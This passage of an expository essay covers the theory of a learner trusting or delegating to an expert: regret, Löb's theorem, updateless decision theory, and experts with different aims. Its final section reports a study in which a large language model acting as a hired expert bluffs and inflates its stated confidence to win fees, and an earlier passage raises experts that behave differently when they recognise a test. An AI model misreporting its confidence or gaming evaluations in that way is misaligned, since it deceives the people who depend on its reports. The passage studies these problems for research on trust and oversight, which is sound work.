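EXP3 allows an expert to get better or worse at any time, but it compares the learner only with the best *single* option. If Alice earns $1 in each of the first 500 rounds and nothing in the next 500, while Carol does the reverse, always choosing either one earns $500. A learner that also earned $500 would have zero regret, though it could have earned $1,000 by switching from Alice to Carol after round 500.

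The auction has a related weakness, because a good record gives a hypothesis money to spend on later failures. After day 6, the realist has $3.50. If Alice then stopped earning anything, the realist could pay for five failures at 60 cents each, even without further allowances, before it could bid no more than the sure 50 cents. After 600 days at an average of 70 cents, it would have gained about $60, enough for 100 failures. Competition reduces this reserve, since a hypothesis promising 69 cents would outbid the realist and save only a cent a day. But the theory doesn't limit how long it can take to notice that an expert has declined.

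The learner that modelled the expert in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' study also depends on her behaviour staying the same, because it assumes that she chooses each action with a fixed probability. The researchers leave experts who are still learning to future work.

An expert may also change because of how the learner treats her. In an example adapted from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice prepares more carefully the more likely the learner is to consult her. If the learner consults her with probability p, her decision is worth 25 + 50p cents. Deciding alone is worth 25p cents more, because the learner benefits from her preparation. A learner that always consults her earns 75 cents with a regret of 25 cents, while one that never does earns 25 cents with no regret, so minimising regret would lead the learner to the worse result.

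### Feedback from selected cases

Learners rarely consult experts on a random sample of questions. Suppose Alice earns 40 cents on hard days and 90 on easy ones, and the learner alone would earn 30 and 80. If it consults her only on hard days, her average will be 40 cents and its own, from the easy days, will be 80. A learner that repeated whatever had earned the most on average would stop consulting Alice, even though she does better than it on both kinds of day.

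Oesterheld and colleagues use promises partly to avoid this mistake. A hypothesis can promise 90 cents for letting Alice decide on an easy day, when the learner expects 80 cents from deciding alone. The learner must then either test the hypothesis on easy days or raise its estimate and earn the higher amount. Each test compares Alice's reward with that day's promise, so hard days don't count against her.

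Another solution is to choose at random when to consult her, as in a randomised trial. EXP3 does this in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that it works but don't want rationality to depend on randomness that the environment can't predict.

Promises don't remove every bias, because the criterion doesn't specify when the tests must take place. In a proof about games, Oesterheld and colleagues construct players that test a rival strategy only when the opponent is punishing it. The strategy fails every test, so the players reject it forever, even if it would have done well at other times. A learner could likewise reject a good expert who did badly whenever it tested her. The theorems about average rewards avoid this by assuming that rewards don't depend in this way on when the learner tests. That assumption may fail if an expert can recognise a test, since she could then do badly,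 or do well, only when the learner is checking.

Finally, both theories assume that the learner sees a reward every time it delegates. If the outcomes never become known, the expert can make any number of decisions without acquiring a track record.

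## Can knowing the expert's design and aims replace checking its estimates?

A learner that never finds out how an expert's decisions turn out may still know how the expert makes them. Someone who plays chess against a strong program usually can't predict its next move. If they always could, they would play as well as it does. They can still expect the program to win, because they know that it searches for winning moves and is good at finding them.

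A theory of trust must allow for a learner that can't predict what the expert will do, so the trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about what the expert is like. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this the Vingean principle and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The principle also applies to an agent's trust in its later selves, because a capable agent has to do some new thinking in each situation and so can't know all its choices beforehand.

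Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. If the only possible modification is to fix one of the expert's choices in advance, trusting the expert is close to being willing to delegate that choice to it.

### Why a prover can't trust an equally strong prover

Suppose the learner acts only on what it can prove from a set of axioms T, such as the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. The expert uses the same axioms, and it will press a certain button only if it finds a proof that pressing the button is safe. The learner knows all this about the expert's design, so it tries to reason as follows:

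1. If the expert presses the button, then T proves that pressing it is safe.
2. If T proves that pressing it is safe, then pressing it is safe.
3. So if the expert presses the button, pressing it is safe.

The learner relies on T for everything else, but it can take step 2 only if it could prove for itself that the button is safe, and then it doesn't need the expert. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, by which T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if T already proves A. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

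The obstacle is easiest to see when A is false. "If T proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3" amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that T can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. For other claims, suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Let L be a sentence that refers to itself, like the earlier one about its own price, and means "if T proves L, then A". The proof of Löb's theorem then goes like this:

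1. If T proves L, then T can also verify that it proves L. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of A. So if T proves L, it proves A.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1. Since T also proves "if T proves A, then A", it proves "if T proves L, then A".
3. That last sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves A.

The theorem applies equally to a later self and to someone else because it depends only on their axioms. A learner can trust an expert with weaker axioms. For example, set theory proves that everything provable from the axioms of arithmetic is true. But a learner usually wants an expert who can prove at least as much as it can. And if each expert had to trust another in the same way, the axioms would get weaker with each step.

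Trusting proofs too freely causes a different problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches either run into the Löbian obstacle or let an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button someday, but may skip today if it can prove that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed. If the later self may reason the same way, the agent can skip every day and never press it.

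### What probabilities change

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A learner that reasons with probabilities doesn't have to prove that the expert's conclusions are true. It can be 99% sure that the button is safe if the expert presses it, then decide whether the remaining 1% risk is acceptable.

The old proof fails for a logical inductor at step 1, which requires T to verify exactly what it proves. A logical inductor's estimates of its own prices are only approximate, so the Self-Trust theorem needs a continuous threshold.

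Getting around Löb's theorem makes trust possible, but it doesn't give the learner a reason to trust any particular reasoner. Armstrong didn't prove that any agent would trust its later self. Demski and colleagues try to supply such a result.

### An agent that leaves its later choices alone

Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In each situation, it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew that the situation would arise. More exactly, it chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

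E_π(u | I do a in this situation),

where u is how well things turn out for the agent, and π is its original set of probabilities, before it learned anything about the situation.

A standard puzzle shows why this matters for trust. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, it has nothing to gain from paying, so it refuses. Its earlier self would therefore have wanted to force it to pay, even though both have the same prior and aims.

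The earlier argument for trusting a later self doesn't cover this case, because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. An updateless agent pays, so its earlier self has no reason to interfere.

Demski and colleagues consider two versions of the theory. The first, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. They easily prove that it never gains by modifying itself, as long as only its outward behaviour affects the results. But this isn't really trust, because a single calculation settles everything, so there is no later choice to trust.

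The other version, UDT 1.0, chooses separately in each situation without knowing what it will do in the others, which can lead to bad choices. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. It therefore presses red, although it would get more if it could force both choices to be green.

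Any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to rule out such cases. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in it also looks at least as good. They find this unsatisfying because the trust then comes directly from assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

Theorem 3 replaces that assumption. It says that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself, given five premises. The formal version doesn't mention time, but it is easiest to imagine one choice now and another later:

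- **Limited Self-Modification:** each modification fixes exactly one other choice, and can't fix it to be a further modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** fixing a later choice is worth the same as doing something outwardly identical now and then making that choice anyway. In other words, nobody rewards or punishes the modification itself.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** if the agent assumes that its later choice will be whichever one belongs to the best combination of choices, it expects to do at least as well as with any specific combination. (The argmax is the option with the highest value.)
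- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the later choice that looks best on its own also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will choose whatever its rule recommends, but it doesn't have to know what that will be.

To see how these fit together, suppose the agent is thinking of fixing its later choice to b.

1. By Fairness, fixing b is worth the same as an ordinary action now followed by b later.
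2. That is worth no more than the best specific combination of an ordinary action now and any choice later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best specific combination is worth no more than acting now and later choosing whatever belongs to the best combination.
4. By Action Coordination, that later choice is the one that looks best on its own.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will make that choice anyway.

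So fixing b is worth no more than the best ordinary action.

### Valuing a choice before knowing what it is

The third premise carries most of the weight. Let b* stand for "the later choice that belongs to the best combination, whatever it is", which is a description, like P. The premise is

max E_π(u | a now, b* later) ≥ max E_π(u | a now, b later),

where the left side takes the best present action a, and the right side takes the best specific pair of a and b.

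An unbounded agent can meet this requirement easily, because it knows which choice b* is. A bounded agent might currently give itself a 60% chance of winning a chess game if it later plays one move, and 55% if it plays another, without having worked out which move its rule will recommend. The premise still requires it to expect at least a 60% chance of winning from the recommended move. If it expects only 57%, it would rather commit to the first move now.

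The agent doesn't need to predict its later choice, but it must rate that choice as highly as if it could. Demski and colleagues admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The premise also closely resembles Value, which requires the learner to expect at least as much from the expert's unseen choice as from any specific option. The theorem therefore partly assumes the trust it should explain. Because the premise only sets a minimum, it would also be satisfied by an agent that wrongly expected its later move to give it an 80% chance of winning. That agent would leave its later self unchanged out of overconfidence. The theorem shows that an agent satisfying the premise won't want to change itself, but it doesn't show that the agent's later choices deserve trust.

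*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned notes, relaxes the premise. If the agent's expectation falls short of the required level by at most ε, no modification can look better by more than ε. This is easy to confirm because the proof uses the premise only once. In the chess example, fixing the move would gain at most 3 percentage points. The notes also claim that ε shrinks to zero on average if the agent learns as Oesterheld and colleagues describe. That claim is less secure, and it requires the agent to see its rewards, so it doesn't help with predictions that nobody can check.

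Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction. One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its original opinions, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. They suggest extra conditions that might solve this, but haven't proved that they do.

### What changes with a different expert

Theorem 3 is about one agent at different times. Demski and colleagues list trust between agents as a further application, including people's trust in AI systems and AI systems' willingness to let people correct them. But they say that such theorems need much more development before people can draw much practical advice from them.

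The fifth premise would be the hardest to transfer to a different expert. Under it, the agent is certain that its later self will choose whatever is best according to the agent's own original probabilities and aims. A learner can know the expert's design in full and still lack this certainty. The expert who tests machines for faults updates her opinions perfectly, but from a different prior than the learner's. Because the learner knows exactly how she reasons, it knows not to let her decide about the 70-cent ticket.

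Knowing an expert's design is therefore useful mainly for working out whether her choices will suit the learner, which depends on both what she wants and what she believes.

### Experts with different aims

Value assumes that the expert combines her own probabilities with the learner's aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets the expert choose whatever is best by her own standards, while the learner judges the results by its own.

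They prove that a learner should be willing to delegate every decision only if the expert's preferences match its own very closely. Whenever the learner would prefer one option to another after finding out exactly what the expert believes and wants, the expert must prefer that option too. (The theorem assumes that the expert is certain of her own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible options is rich enough.) An expert who cares twice as much about every dollar meets this condition, because she ranks gambles in the same order. If the two would disagree about even one pair of options, someone could offer a choice between those options that matters only when the expert has those beliefs and aims, and the learner would not want to delegate that choice.

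Delegating a single decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a main box is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8, and the learner can open it or leave it shut. Opening it is worth $2 on average, so the learner would open it if deciding alone. An expert can first look in another box, which rules out one of the two amounts that aren't in the main box. But opening the main box is worth either $4 more or $3 less to her than to the learner, and the learner doesn't know which.

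| Who decides | When they open the box | Learner's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Always | $2.00 |
| Expert with the learner's aims | Unless she has ruled out $8 | $2.33 |
| Expert who gets an extra $4 | Always | $2.00 |
| Expert who gets $3 less | Only if she has ruled out −$5 | $1.83 |

If the two biases are equally likely, delegating is worth about $1.92, so the learner should decide alone. The expert's information would be worth 33 cents if she shared the learner's aims, but her bias costs the learner more than that.

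A smaller bias would do no harm here. After ruling out $8, the expert knows that opening the box is worth −$1 on average to the learner. After ruling out $3, she knows it is worth $1.50. So if opening the box were worth up to $1 more to her than to the learner, or up to $1.50 less, she would still make the choices the learner wants. Delegating every decision is much more demanding, because an expert who can face *any* decision will eventually face one where the options are close enough in value for her bias to matter.

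If the learner doesn't know what decision is coming, Herrmann and colleagues suggest averaging over the decisions it expects. They adapt the scores for accepting and rejecting gambles that Molinari used. Total Trust involves every such score, but this learner needs only one, with weights that reflect how likely the learner is to face each gamble.

They also consider the expert's "reach", the decisions and options available to her. In another example, the learner has access to three boxes, and the expert has access to those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the learner earns about 67 cents per box when it decides alone and $1.90 when the expert decides, even though they have identical beliefs and aims. The learner should be willing to pay her a fee of $1 a box. Greater reach can also be dangerous, because an expert who has different aims may have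 much more harmful options.

Some of these losses disappear if the learner can see what the expert knows. If it learned which amount she had ruled out, it could make the decision itself and earn $2.33 whatever her aims were. But it would usually have to rely on her to tell it, and she might have a reason to lie.

### Experts who want to be chosen

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an expert that earns a fee whenever the learner hires it, even if it then fails. The motivating example is an AI system that reports its confidence in each task, such as writing software. For every task, the expert knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. The learner then either hires the expert or does the task alone, which always works but takes more effort. The learner sees the expert's result only if it hires the expert.

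The learner doesn't know how able the expert is, or whether it is honest or "strategic", meaning that it cares only about its fees. If success is worth r, doing the task alone costs e, and the fee is c, the learner should hire the expert when the chance of success is above

1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose success is worth $10, doing the task alone costs $6, and the expert's fee is $3. The learner should then hire the expert if the expert's chance of success is above 70%. Suppose also that 60% of tasks are easy, and that this chance is 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. An honest expert saves the learner $2 on each easy task, or $1.20 per task overall.

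Arghal and colleagues analyse a game with two rounds. In the second, a strategic expert has no future fees to protect, so it claims high confidence on every task if the learner uses its reports. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is strategic. Then 80% of tasks will get a high report, and the chance of success on those is 75%. Hiring the expert is still worthwhile, but it saves only 50 cents on each of those tasks, or 40 cents per task overall. The learner loses two-thirds of the benefit even though it knows exactly how a strategic expert behaves.

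Here the learner will keep hiring only if high reports on easy tasks are at least (70 − 30)/(90 − 70) = 2 times as common as bluffs on hard ones. This condition holds if the learner thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the expert is honest.

The first round is different because the expert has a reputation to protect. Even so, Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic expert never reports honestly in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other. If the learner expected only honest reports, it would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck. Bluffing would then not hurt the expert's reputation, so the expert would bluff.

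How much it bluffs depends on how secure its reputation is. If the learner hires only after a high report, the results are:

| Would the learner still trust the expert next time? | How often a strategic expert bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Yes, even after a failure | Always |
| After a success but not a failure | Always, if this fee matters enough compared with the next; otherwise sometimes |
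| No, whatever the result | Always, if this fee matters more than the next; otherwise sometimes |

In the middle case, "enough" means more than the chance of failure multiplied by the value of the next fee. With the numbers above, a bluff fails 70% of the time, so the expert always bluffs if it values this fee at more than 0.7 times the next one. A better reputation can lead to more bluffing because the learner is more willing to excuse a failure.

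A strategic expert can also understate its confidence, but only if the learner thinks the expert is less than 50% likely to be honest. The expert then reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, so the learner treats a low report as a sign that the task is easy. Honest experts always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic experts have to outnumber them to reverse what the reports mean.

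Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model in the expert's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts constant bluffing, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how willing the learner would be to hire it. In a further test with real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked outside the game, and playing the game raised this to 19. The game also made its reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

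Given the model's measured behaviour, a learner that took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what it could gain from an honest expert. If the learner knew exactly how the model misreported, it would recover less than a third of that loss. It couldn't recover the rest by being more sceptical, because the reports no longer contain that information.

The learner could do better by changing the expert's incentives. If the expert in the $3 fee example had to pay $5 whenever it failed, bluffing on a hard task would lose it 50 cents on average, while an easy task would still earn it $2.50. It would then have no reason to bluff. But the learner in Arghal and colleagues' model can't impose such a penalty. If nobody could ever check the prediction, nobody else could impose one either, because they would never know when the expert owed it.
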